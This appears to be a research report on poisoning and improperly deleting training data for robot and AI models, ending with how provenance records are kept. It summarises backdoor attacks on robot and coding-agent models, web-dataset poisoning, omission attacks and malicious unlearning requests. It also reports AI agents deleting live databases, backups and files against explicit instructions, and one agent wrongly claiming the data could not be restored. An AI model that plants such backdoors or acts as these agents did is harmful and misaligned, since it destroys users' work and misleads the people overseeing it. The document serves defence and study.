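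Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, reproduced the State Backdoor attack on smolVLA with two public datasets. They poisoned 20% of the recordings, twice the original share, and got success rates of 86% and 74%. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the original results because they scored the model's predicted movements on stored frames instead of running a robot arm. Two other published attacks, tested at the original poisoning rate of 2%, did not work reliably. At least some of the reported attacks seem to depend on details of the setup.

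Simulation results warrant the most caution. Li and colleagues re-ran an older attack that makes a robot drop what it is holding. With a visual trigger, the attack worked in 94% of simulated runs on the π0-fast model, but in only 20% of runs on a real arm with the same kind of model. Their own attack, which makes the arm perform a chosen sequence of movements, averaged a 58.4% success rate across three models in simulation.

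Making a robot fail is easier than making it do what an attacker chooses. A factory arm that fails may only drop a block, but missing a person is already the worst outcome for a pedestrian detector, so an attacker wouldn't need the harder kind of control. However, none of these four teams tested a detector, a car or a delivery robot, and results from models that move an arm for a few seconds at a table may not apply to a model that monitors a street.

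### Whether the number or the share matters

For a firm with a lot of data, it matters greatly whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training set or a fixed number of examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) investigated this for language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

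"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples" describes an experiment on 72 models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Their training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and the models produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but 250 documents were still enough, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

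The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the training data in fine-tuning that taught a finished model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

This finding does not show that 250 recordings, or any fixed number, would be enough to poison a robot. Making a model produce gibberish is an easy goal for an attacker, since the model only has to stop making sense. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the finding doesn't prove that 250 documents could install a complex data-stealing behaviour, or that the attack would work on much larger frontier models. Robots differ further from the models tested because they have to produce movements from changing camera images.

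The arm experiments don't show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned recordings or on their share of the dataset, because each experiment used a small dataset of roughly fixed size. When Li and colleagues raised the poisoned share for one model from 2% to 4%, average success rose from 61% to 75%, and going to 10% added almost nothing. But the number of poisoned recordings rose along with the share. Separating the two effects would require adding the same three poisoned recordings to 320 clean ones, then to 3,200, then to 32,000. Three recordings might be enough for the whole LeRobot collection if the number matters, but an attacker would need the 230 that Bühler and Schutera projected if the share matters.

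### Poisoning datasets from the web

An attacker can more easily add data to someone else's training set when that set comes from the web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes two ways to do this, which it calls split-view and frontrunning poisoning.

Split-view poisoning exploits datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses. The curators look at the picture at each address once, and everyone who uses the dataset downloads the pictures again later. Some of the domains expire in between. An attacker can buy an expired domain and put a different picture at the old address, so that later users train on something the curators never saw. Carlini and colleagues calculated that in 2022 someone could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, for about $60. Publishing a hash of each picture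 alongside its address would let users detect the swap.

Frontrunning works on sites that anyone can edit and that publish snapshots on a predictable schedule. Wikipedia is the main example. Volunteers usually undo vandalism there quickly, but if an attacker edits a page just before the snapshot, the false text stays in the snapshot even after a volunteer removes it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get false text into about 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents this way.

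In 2023, 0.01% looked like a small share, and researchers generally assumed that larger models would need proportionally more poisoned data. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the number of poisoned items matters more, at least for simple attacks on text models, and 40,000 is far more than 250. The old calculation is less alarming for a robot firm, because at the same rate an attacker would control only about 26 of the 262,144 public frames in its training set, a far smaller share than in any of the arm experiments. However, an attacker targeting robots no longer has to buy domains, because open robotics platforms let contributors upload recordings directly.

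### Poisoned data in software agents

A backdoor in a chatbot produces bad text, but in a software agent it can produce a command that the agent then runs on the user's computer.

Hu and colleagues tested whether an outsider could achieve this with web text alone. They poisoned 0.1% of the text used for the first stage of training and kept the data for all later stages clean. Their largest model, with 4 billion weights, ran the attacker's command in response to 92.7% of test requests when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and 10.5% when it was a string of rare characters. Both figures overstate how often a single attempt would succeed, because the agent got 32 tries at each request and one bad command was enough to count.

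The attack also used a lot of poison. At 0.1%, it came to about 100 million tokens (word fragments), more than 200 times as much as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the success rate with the rare-character trigger fell to 1.4%. Making a model take a dangerous action seems to require more poison than making it produce gibberish. But the attack worked better on larger models. With the file-path trigger, its success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest, and current commercial agents use much larger models than any of these.

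Right after the first stage of training, the backdoor hardly showed even when the trigger was present, because the model hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation. It appeared after Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on clean examples of an agent at work. A firm could therefore check a downloaded base model, find nothing, and then bring out the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on its own clean data.

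Attackers can also target the later stages. In *Trained to betray* (2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft warn that a poisoned dataset or checkpoint (a saved copy of a trained model) can cause a coding agent to run malicious code. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta*, in which Syros and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data of two open models and ran the models in three coding-agent programs. The attacks succeeded up to 96.2% of the time.

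The poisoned fine-tuning made the models worse at programming, which might have deterred users. Syros and colleagues repaired this with a short round of reinforcement learning, and the backdoor survived. Some of the repaired models scored higher than the clean originals on standard benchmarks, so a developer comparing scores would have a reason to choose a poisoned model.

In this scenario, the attacker controls the whole fine-tuning process and publishes the finished model for others to download. A firm that builds on it never receives the poisoned data, so its own provenance record could show only that the model hadn't changed since the download.

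### What people can find by reading the data

Some of the poisoned data in these experiments was crude. Each of Bühler and Schutera's poisoned recordings repeats a single still image throughout, which anyone who played one would notice. Syros and colleagues' backdoor almost disappeared without text in the poisoned examples in which the model acknowledges the trigger, and a reviewer could have found this text. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents, by contrast, read like ordinary technical notes.

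Even thorough screening can miss harmful training data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., November 2026) reported that poisoned examples that do little by themselves can create a backdoor in small models when mixed with clean, contrasting ones. Reviewers who judge examples one at a time could miss an effect that depends on the combination.

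### Sabotage by insiders

Few cases of insiders sabotaging model training are public, and the best known probably didn't involve data. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It said its commercial products were unaffected, and rejected online claims that he had disrupted thousands of processors and caused more than $10 million of damage. The company later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

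The dismissal and the lawsuit are well established. ByteDance alleges that he acted maliciously. The detailed accounts of his methods came largely from anonymous posts, which described tampering with code rather than training data. If those accounts are right, a provenance record that covered only the data would have shown nothing unusual.

The small number of known cases is weak evidence that sabotage is rare. Banerjee, writing for the compute policy team at the research group IAPS, could think of hardly any successful sabotage operations and suspected survivorship bias. Victims don't like to publicise a compromise, attackers have no reason to advertise one, and the most successful operations are never discovered.

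Attackers could also manipulate data through outside contractors. Souly and colleagues note that companies often gather fine-tuning data from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that the feasibility of this has been studied less than that of poisoning the web. An infiltrator at a labelling firm could change labels during normal work.

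## Improper deletion of data

Deleting training data can change a model's behaviour without leaving a doctored frame or false label to find. In one set of experiments, researchers made a model misread an image of their choice by deleting 20 of its 400 training images. The model's overall accuracy barely changed.

### When a deletion is improper

A deletion is improper if it is unauthorised, goes beyond its authorised scope or is not recorded. Suppose the robot firm lets an engineer delete duplicate frames, and she deletes 300 without logging it. The deletion is improper even if all 300 were duplicates, because nobody can now check whether they were.

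Data can also be missing for legitimate reasons:

| Why the data is missing | In the delivery robot's case | When it would be improper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody collected it | The robots never went out in snow | Never, because nobody deleted anything |
| Quality filtering | A script removes frames from a blocked lens | The script removes other frames too, or keeps no list |
| Expired retention | The firm deletes raw video after two years, under its own policy | Someone deletes the video early, or during a legal order to keep it |
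| Lawful erasure | A passer-by asks the firm to delete its pictures of her | The firm deletes unrelated pictures, or keeps no note of what it did |

A detector trained without footage of snow may do badly in snow, whether the firm never filmed any or somebody deleted it. The difference matters when the firm tries to find and repair the gap, because only deleted footage might be listed in an earlier manifest or survive in a backup.

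Withholding data falls just outside the definition. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) treats withholding and deletion as one attack, "training data reduction", usually carried out by an insider or a supplier. Its example is a shared project to improve a legal language model, in which one participant holds back every document about a particular statute. He has deceived his partners but deleted nothing from their dataset, and their records would show nothing missing.

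### Filters, failed tests and erasure requests

Suppose a firm approves a script that deletes blurred frames. Cameras need longer exposures in the dark, so people walking at night come out blurred, and the script deletes every frame that shows a pedestrian after sunset. The deletion is harmful, but it is proper if the firm approved a numerical blur threshold and the script logged each deletion. It is improper if the firm approved only the removal of unusable frames and annotators could have drawn boxes around the pedestrians in most of the deleted frames.

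Defences against data poisoning can delete legitimate data. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) proposes a defence called BaDLoss, which tracks the model's error on each example during training and removes examples whose error changes in an unusual way. The paper warns that BaDLoss may be more likely to flag data from minority classes, because the error on rare examples is less stable. Removing this data could worsen the model's existing weaknesses on those classes.

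Deleting failed tests can be improper even when an engineer has permission to delete the files, because the purpose of the permission also matters. Suppose a robot fails 14 of 200 braking tests, nine of them because a camera cable had come loose. The day before a safety review, a validation engineer with permission to clear old files deletes all 14 and reports 186 passes out of 186. The deletion is improper even if she logged every file, because her permission to free storage did not allow her to choose what the reviewers would see. If she had excluded only the nine faulty runs and explained why, she would have reported 186 passes out of 191, or 97.4%, and the reviewers could have judged the exclusions.

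An erasure request can lead to a much larger deletion than the person asked for. Suppose a passer-by asks a firm to erase footage of her. She appears in four frames of a 600-frame recording, but an engineer deletes the whole recording because that is quicker. Her request justifies deleting only those four frames. Deleting the other 596 may still be proper if the firm's own rules allow it, but the provenance record should then give the firm's decision, not her request, as the reason.

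### How an omission attack works

An omission attack poisons training data only by removing examples. *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks* (Barash, Farchi and colleagues, 2021) tests attacks meant to make the trained model give a single input a particular wrong label while behaving normally otherwise.

He can read the whole training set and remove items, but cannot add or edit any. The number he may remove is at most the square root of the size of the set. That allows 20 deletions from 400 examples, and would allow 1,024 from the robot firm's 1,048,576 frames, or just under 0.1%.

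The simplest method is to remove the target's nearest neighbours. The attacker measures each training example's distance from the target, ignores the examples that already carry the label he wants, and deletes the closest of the rest. For photographs, Barash and colleagues used a neural network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, then compared the lists.

The paper also tests two methods that require training models. The greedy method trains a model without each example in turn, deletes the example whose absence most weakens the correct answer, and repeats. With 400 examples and 20 deletions, that takes about 7,800 training runs. The genetic method starts with random sets of examples to delete, then mixes and varies the most effective sets over many rounds.

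### Two deletions that change a vote

A simple example shows why removing neighbours works. Suppose a robot decides whether to stop by taking the majority label of the three stored scenes most similar to the one in front of it. For one street scene, the five most similar stored scenes are labelled, from nearest to farthest, stop, stop, go, stop, go.

1. With nothing deleted, the three nearest vote stop, stop, go, and the robot stops.
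2. After one deletion, the three nearest are stop, go, stop, and the robot still stops.
3. After two deletions, the three nearest are go, stop, go, and the robot drives on.

In the firm's dataset, that is 2 frames in 1,048,576, or about 0.0002%. All the remaining frames are genuine, and their labels are correct.

A real pedestrian detector is a neural network, which doesn't classify images by a vote among stored frames. Networks tend to produce similar outputs for similar images, so deleting the images most like the target can still change the output, though less predictably. A robot's camera also records many nearly identical frames in a row, and an attacker might have to delete all of them to remove one scene.

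### What the theorem proves

Barash and colleagues support the attack with a theorem about any learner that reliably keeps its overall error below some limit, e. The attacker picks a neighbourhood around the target in which scenes with the label he wants make up more than a share γ of all scenes, where γ is larger than e. He then removes every example in the neighbourhood that has the other label. The theorem has two parts, and both hold with high probability if the learner has enough data:

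- Within the neighbourhood, the learner gives the attacker's label to at least γ − e of all scenes.
- Its overall error stays below e + γ′, where γ′ is an upper limit on the share of scenes in the neighbourhood whose true label is the other one.

Suppose e is 1%, γ is 5% and γ′ is 0.2%. After the attack, the neighbourhood scenes that the learner labels "go" make up at least 4% of all scenes, because a learner with less than 1% error on the altered data cannot get many of the neighbourhood's "go" scenes wrong. Its overall error is still below 1.2% because the attack affects so few scenes.

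The theorem doesn't prove that the target's label will change, because the scenes it guarantees will get the label "go" could all be scenes where "go" was correct. It also assumes the attacker can clear the whole neighbourhood, however many deletions that takes. The evidence that a limited number of deletions can change a chosen answer comes from the experiments.

### Success rates with and without knowledge of the model

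Barash and colleagues attacked nine kinds of learner, including decision trees, support vector machines (which separate classes with a boundary) and several neural networks. In each run they trained a model, chose an input, deleted training examples, retrained, and checked whether the retrained model got that input wrong. An attacker who didn't know the victim's model could substitute another model or rely on distances alone. The table shows the range of their leading results.

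| Data | Examples, and most removed | Success when the attacker knew the model | Success when he didn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial points in two groups | 400; 20 | 58% to 99% | 17% to 90% |
| MNIST, handwritten digits (two classes) | 400; 20 | 82% to 100% | 15% to 80% |
| IMDB, texts about films | 50,000; 223 | 80% | Not tested |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs (ten classes) | 2,500; 50 | Not tested | 14% to 25% |

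The change in overall accuracy was negligible in every experiment. A firm that tested its model on fresh examples would therefore be unlikely to notice the attack unless those examples included the target.

Against a small neural network on the two-class digits, the attack always succeeded when the attacker knew the network's exact configuration. Without that knowledge, it succeeded 45% of the time with the nearest-neighbour method and 27% of the time with the genetic method and a stand-in model. An insider at the robot firm might well know the configuration, but an outside annotator probably wouldn't.

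The omission attack was weakest on photographs, the data most similar to a robot's camera images. For two of the networks, its success rate averaged 14.5%, compared with 8.5% for earlier poisoning attacks in a published benchmark.

None of these experiments involved a robot, and the attacker had the advantage of knowing exactly which input he wanted the model to get wrong. A delivery robot approaching a wheelchair user records her in dozens of frames, from changing distances and angles, and an attacker would have to make the detector miss her in enough of them to prevent braking. He might do better to delete every training frame that shows a wheelchair.

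*Debiasing Backdoor Attack* (Wu, He et al., 2022) tested that cruder kind of deletion on digits and faces by randomly deleting a growing share of one class, such as the images of the digit 8. With the whole class deleted, the model's accuracy on it was 0%, because a model cannot learn a label that is absent from its training data. A detector trained without images of wheelchair users might still recognise some of them from its examples of other people. Deleting a whole category is also easier to notice than deleting two frames.

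### Later research on removing examples

No published study appears to have repeated the omission attack on a robot or a driving model. Later researchers have mostly removed examples to find out which data a prediction depends on, and their methods would also help an attacker.

*How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) looked for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would change a given prediction. Testing every possible set would take far too long, so the method estimated each example's influence mathematically. For simple text classifiers, it often found relatively small sets that changed the prediction. The aim was to help people contest a model's decisions, because a decision's dependence on a few badly labelled examples is a reason to overturn it.

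*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used deletion to compare methods of measuring how training examples influence a model. For each of 100 test items that the model classified correctly, the study removed the training examples that a method rated most influential, retrained the model and checked whether it now misclassified the item. This is essentially an omission attack used for measurement. The study repeated each retraining with three different random starting points. Real attackers would need the same precaution, since they usually can't control the randomness in the firm's training run.

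Other evidence suggests that it gets harder to alter a model by omitting data as the dataset grows. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) studied image generators and found that removing training examples changed the generated pictures less as the training set grew. Some pictures didn't depend on any particular example. If detectors behave similarly, omission would work best on rare scenes, because even a large dataset may contain only a handful of them.

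According to the 2025 paper on training data reduction, omitting data is likely to make a language model less knowledgeable, with more errors or "I don't know" answers on the missing topic, rather than make it behave wrongly in new ways. Such a gap is still dangerous in a pedestrian detector, because if the detector doesn't recognise a person, it draws no box and the robot doesn't brake.

### Why screening can't find missing data

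Firms commonly defend against poisoning by screening a dataset for suspicious items. *SAGE* (2026), a method for cleaning poisoned training data, describes poisoning as the injection of malicious examples. It notes that altered examples with a correct-looking label are harder to detect than those with a false label. An omission attack is harder still to detect, because a reviewer could open every remaining frame and find nothing wrong. Barash and colleagues consider their attack immune to such screening for the same reason.

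Screening could make the damage worse. If someone has already deleted most of the frames with wheelchairs, a filter that removes unusual frames may also remove the few that remain.

Firms can find large gaps by counting. If the robot firm knows that about 3,000 of its frames should show people in wheelchairs and finds only 40, something has gone wrong. But the firm needs to know what number to expect, and counting by category won't reveal two missing street scenes. Barash and colleagues acknowledge that a defender who knows the original size of the dataset may detect an omission, and a manifest would give the firm that size.

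### Losing labels, tests, metadata and logs

Losing labels can do more harm than losing the images they describe. Suppose someone accidentally deletes the label files for 2,000 frames used to train a pedestrian detector. If the training program skips frames without label files, the detector learns from 2,000 fewer examples. But if the program treats a missing file as a sign that the frame contains no pedestrians, it trains the detector to ignore any pedestrians in those frames, which has the same effect as deliberately relabelling the frames as empty.

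Deleting difficult test frames can distort later release decisions as well as the current one. If a firm deletes a frame of a child stepping out from behind a van, it may not notice when a future detector starts missing children in that situation. If it deletes the whole test set, it can't repeat the test that justified its last release.

Deleting metadata as clutter can remove information the firm needs. Engineers need the recording numbers to make sure that neighbouring frames of one video aren't split between the training and test sets. Without times and places, the firm may be unable to find the frames that a passer-by has asked it to erase.

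A firm can use training logs to trace which data went into which model. Suppose it discovers that an annotator approved thousands of frames without looking at them. If the logs have been deleted, the firm may have to treat every detector trained since the annotator was hired as suspect.

### Malicious requests to delete data

An attacker who can persuade a dataset's owner to delete data may not need to break into the dataset. European and Californian privacy laws give people a right to have their data deleted, and that right can extend to the data's influence on a trained model. Removing this influence is called machine unlearning. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (Gao, Garg et al., 2022) defines ideal unlearning as producing the model that would have resulted from training from scratch without the deleted example. Because retraining a large model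 is expensive, researchers have developed shortcuts that adjust the existing weights.

*Unlearn and Burn* (2024) describes an attack on systems that don't check whether the data in a deletion request was ever in the training set. The attacker designs false examples and asks the model's owner to unlearn them, which damages the model's accuracy, in general or on a chosen class. He can design them using full access to the model, or using only queries that return its error on examples he chooses. The attack can remain very effective even if he has no access to the training data. It wouldn't work against a firm that retrained from scratch, because the firm would find nothing to remove.

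*Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) describes a simple defence against false examples, in which the model's owner keeps a table of hashes of the training data and rejects any deletion request whose data doesn't match. The paper then shows how an attacker can get around this by requesting the deletion of genuine, unaltered data. In the scenario that gives the attacker the most knowledge, he colludes with a developer and can see the whole training set. The attack resembles an omission attack, except that privacy law lets the attacker have the data removed. It also doesn't fit the definition of improper deletion neatly, because the firm has authority for every removal and may record them all correctly.

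A deletion can also activate poison that is already in the data. *FedMUA* (2025) describes an earlier attack in which someone adds poisoned examples and camouflage examples that hide their effect, then asks the owner to unlearn the camouflage. In the robot's case, the attacker might contribute 500 frames in which people with orange umbrellas have no boxes and 500 in which they have the correct boxes. When the firm deletes the correctly labelled frames at the attacker's request, only the harmful ones remain. *FedMUA* itself extends malicious unlearning requests to federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model without pooling their data.

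Some attackers may only want to waste the owner's time and money. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a "slow-down" attack that uses carefully altered data to trigger the unlearning process far more often than normal, which greatly increases the owner's computing costs.

These attacks are harder to predict when many people make requests. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) points out that in a large system, malicious requests will arrive mixed with ordinary ones. The ordinary requests can strengthen an attack by removing more of what the model has learned, or thwart it by stabilising the model.

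A robot firm seems less exposed to improper deletion than a company that trains on its users' uploads, because few passers-by know which recorded frames show them. The risk is greater for firms that use open robotics datasets whose contributors can withdraw their recordings.

Deletion can also harm the person who asked for it. Gao and colleagues show that someone who can query a model before and after a deletion may be able to work out what was in the deleted record. In a simplified case, a model outputs the sum of its training values. If the sum falls from 1,000 to 958 after the deletion, the deleted value was 42. Their attacks worked on several kinds of model, and recovered deleted sentences in full from simple language models.

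### Accidental losses

One of the largest documented accidental deletions happened at Kyoto University in December 2021. Kyoto University's *Data loss in storage* (2021) attributes it to a problem with the backup program for the supercomputer's storage system. Over about 43 hours, the program deleted roughly 34 million files (77 terabytes) belonging to 14 research groups. The university couldn't restore the data of four of the groups from backups.

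The supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), accepted full responsibility. According to Silicon Republic's *Software error causes 34m research files to be lost at Kyoto University*, HPE had updated a script that was meant to delete log files more than ten days old. The new version overwrote the old one while it was still running, which left some of the script's variables undefined. Such scripts often use a variable to hold the name of the folder to clean, and if that variable is empty, the delete command can apply to a much larger part of the disk. The script was authorised to delete only old logs but deleted far more, so the deletion was improper even though nobody intended harm.

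Kyoto University suspended the backups and resumed them at the end of January 2022. Its *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems* advised users that they might need to copy important files to another system themselves.

Ordinary office software can lose data too. SCSC's collection of incidents in which data may have been a cause includes one where Excel silently deleted Covid-19 test results.

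More recent incidents involve AI agents. In July 2025, an agent made by the programming company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so the agent was supposed to change nothing. By SaaStr's account, he had warned it of this eleven times in capital letters, and the database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

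The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it manually. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the database belonged to a demo app, although the data was real, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. Many reports repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked". An agent's account of its own actions is no substitute for a log, and this agent had just been wrong about whether the data could be restored.

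The agent's access rights allowed the deletion even though its instructions forbade it. Replit was using one database for both testing and live data. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate the two automatically, improve its recovery tools and add a mode in which the agent could only plan.

Similar incidents continued in 2026:

- In April, an agent in the programming tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, as Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reported. According to Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, the agent had found an access key in the code of the startup, PocketOS, and it deleted the backups as well.
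- In September, Claude Code deleted about 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*. The user had told it to change only a test copy. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, attributes the mistake to a Windows feature that makes a folder in one place appear in another, so that the agent misjudged where the test copy ended.
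- In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. It deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Cross reports that he got them back only because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them.

An agent working at the speed of the September incident could delete all of the robot firm's 1,048,576 frames in under 40 minutes. The PocketOS and Baude cases also show that the location of a backup matters, because an agent that can reach the backups can delete them along with the originals.

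Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. The count isn't limited to deletions, and Cyera has an interest in a high number because it sells data-security products.

### Deleted data from robots and vehicles

There is no publicly known case of an autonomous system causing harm because someone had deleted its training data. Nor is there a known case from 2026 of a person or program improperly deleting a robot's or vehicle's data. Such harm would be difficult to recognise, however. If a robot hit someone because frames had been deleted from its training data, investigators who looked only at the remaining data would probably blame an ordinary gap in collection.

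The closest vehicle case concerns crash data. In 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on ran through a stop sign in Florida and hit a parked car at about 60 miles per hour, killing a young woman and severely injuring her companion. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that needs constant oversight, so the car wasn't fully autonomous.

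Within about three minutes of the crash, the car packed its video and other sensor data into one file, sent the file to Tesla's server and deleted its own copy, as Electrek (2025) reported from the trial evidence. When the injured man and the dead woman's family sued, Tesla told them it didn't have the data. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) describes how a hacker working for the plaintiffs found the data on a chip from the car. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

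PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* reports that Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied it was intentional. Uploading crash data and then marking the car's copy for deletion was standard practice at the time, so the deletion itself may well have been proper. But the plaintiffs couldn't see what had happened to the file, so their expert had to reconstruct the upload and deletion from traces on the car's computer, years after the crash.

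## What a provenance record contains and how it is captured

In a provenance record, people or programs write down each step as it happens, so no one has to reconstruct the steps later, the way the Tesla plaintiffs' expert had to. W3C's *PROV-DM*, the data model behind the web standard for such records, defines provenance broadly as a record of who and what was involved in making, influencing or passing on a piece of data.

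### How provenance differs from similar records

Several other records and techniques tell a firm something about a file without giving its history.

| Record or technique | What it holds in the delivery robot's case | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptive metadata | The frame's size in pixels, "night", "rain" | How the frame came to be as it is |
| Access log | Engineer 5 opened the file at 10:14 | What she made from it |
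| Backup | An earlier copy of the frame | Who changed the original, and why |
| Watermark | A signal hidden in the pixels that identifies the firm | The labels, and the datasets that include the frame |
| Bill of materials | A list of the detector's components, including dataset version 3 | The steps that turned those components into a detector |

*PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) classifies provenance as one kind of metadata. For example, the time a picture was taken and its size are both metadata, but only the time is part of its provenance.

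Backups and provenance records work best together. If someone paints a pedestrian out of a frame, the record can show that the frame has changed, but the firm needs a backup to restore the original frame.

A bill of materials, an idea that software engineers borrowed from manufacturing, lists a product's parts. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) distinguishes it from build provenance, which describes the process that produced something. Two detectors trained on the same dataset with the same code would have the same bill of materials, even if an engineer had stopped training one of them far too early.

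### Entities, activities and agents

The W3C standard, called PROV, describes any history in terms of entities, activities and agents. According to the documentation of prov, a Python library for such records, an entity can be an object, a file or even an idea, as long as some of its features are fixed. Frames, label files and trained detectors are entities. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a program.

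Named relations connect the three. If a script blurs the faces in frame 5120, the core of the record looks like this in PROV's own notation:

```
used(blurring, original_image)
wasGeneratedBy(blurred_image, blurring)
wasAssociatedWith(blurring, blur_script)
actedOnBehalfOf(blur_script, engineer_5)
```

The last line matters when something goes wrong, because it links the script to the engineer who was responsible for running it.

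### The record of one frame

Here is an invented record for frame 5120, from its capture to its use in training. Each hash is cut to its first four characters.

| Step | Used | Produced | Responsible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capture, 4 May (registered that evening) | Nothing earlier | Original image, 9c41 | Front camera of robot 12 |
| Blurring of faces, 5 May | Image 9c41 | Blurred image, 27be | Blurring script, for engineer 5 |
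| Labelling, 9 May | Image 27be | Label file with one box, d06a | Annotator 31, for the labelling firm |
| Label correction, 16 May | Image 27be, labels d06a | Label file with two boxes, 5f13 | Reviewer 7, for the labelling firm |
| Inclusion in dataset version 3, 1 June | Image 27be, labels 5f13, and the other 1,048,575 frames with their labels | Manifest of version 3, b882 | Build script, for engineer 5 |
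| Training run 58, 3 June | Manifest b882 and the files it lists, training code e4c9 | Detector 3.0, 71da | Training program, for engineer 9 |

Reviewer 7 would also give a reason for her correction, perhaps that the annotator had missed a child behind a bin. In PROV, every revision is a new entity, so both the original label file and her corrected version stay in the record.

The record forms a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. By convention, the arrows lead from later items to earlier ones, so detector 3.0 points to training run 58, which points to manifest b882. The rule about revisions keeps the graph free of loops. If the correction had overwritten the label file, it would have been both the input and output of one step, and nobody could have told which version came first.

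Stokes, England and Kane (2021) point out in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* that people can follow such a graph in either direction. An engineer can find what detector 3.0 learned from by following the arrows back to every frame, label and annotator. If the firm discovers that annotator 31 approved frames without opening them, it can start from her label files and follow the arrows in the other direction to every dataset and detector that used them. If one of those detectors was an auto-labeller, the search continues through the labels that detector drew on newer frames. The firm can then retrain only the affected models.

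A path in the graph can show that an activity used an input without showing that the input affected the result. *PROV-DM* gives the example of an artist who mixes paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint, but the painting doesn't derive from it. Similarly, the record can show that training run 58 used frame 5120, but not whether the frame affected the detector.

### Fields that reveal a change or a removal

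Comparing a file's hash with the recorded one shows whether the file has changed. Suppose someone erases the second box from the label file on 20 May. The altered file's hash is 83f0, which doesn't match the 5f13 in the record. If nobody notices before 1 June, the build script's entry will list 83f0 among the hashes of its input files, although no earlier step produced a file with that hash. The build entry exposes the change only if the script hashes the file it reads, rather than copying the hash from reviewer 7's entry.

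A frame's own entries don't show its removal, so the firm also needs a record of the dataset. PROV treats a dataset as a collection with its own provenance, including which items it contained at each point in time. If version 2 contained 1,000,000 frames and the record shows 50,000 additions and 1,424 deletions, version 3 should contain 1,048,576. A manifest with 1,045,576 lines would mean that 3,000 frames were missing without an entry. The firm should compare the lists as well as the totals, since the totals would still match if someone deleted 3,000 frames and added 3,000 others.

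A proper deletion gets its own entry. Suppose the firm deletes the unblurred original of frame 5120 on 12 May to protect the privacy of the people in it. PROV calls this invalidation. *Interface WasInvalidatedBy*, a reference page for programmers, gives the standard's definition, under which nobody can use the entity afterwards. PROV allows extra fields for particular purposes, so the firm can also record who authorised the deletion and what the authorisation covered.

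Klyne, a contributor to the standard, argued during its drafting that recording destruction would help people find inconsistencies. If a training run in June lists image 9c41 among its inputs after another entry says the image was destroyed, either somebody kept a copy of the unblurred picture or one of the two entries is false.

The prov documentation stresses that PROV captures someone's account of what happened. Two people can give conflicting accounts in valid PROV, and the record alone can't settle which is right. For this reason, the standard lets users record the provenance of a provenance record, such as who wrote it and when. Preventing someone from secretly rewriting the record requires separate techniques.

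### Entries by hand, by the pipeline and by the operating system

The simplest way to capture all this is to have people write it down. They don't need special software, but they forget steps, make mistakes and can lie. It is also slow, since making six entries for each of the robot firm's frames, at five seconds an entry, would take about 8,700 hours. Manual entries are still useful, because only a person can explain why she corrected a label or who authorised a deletion.

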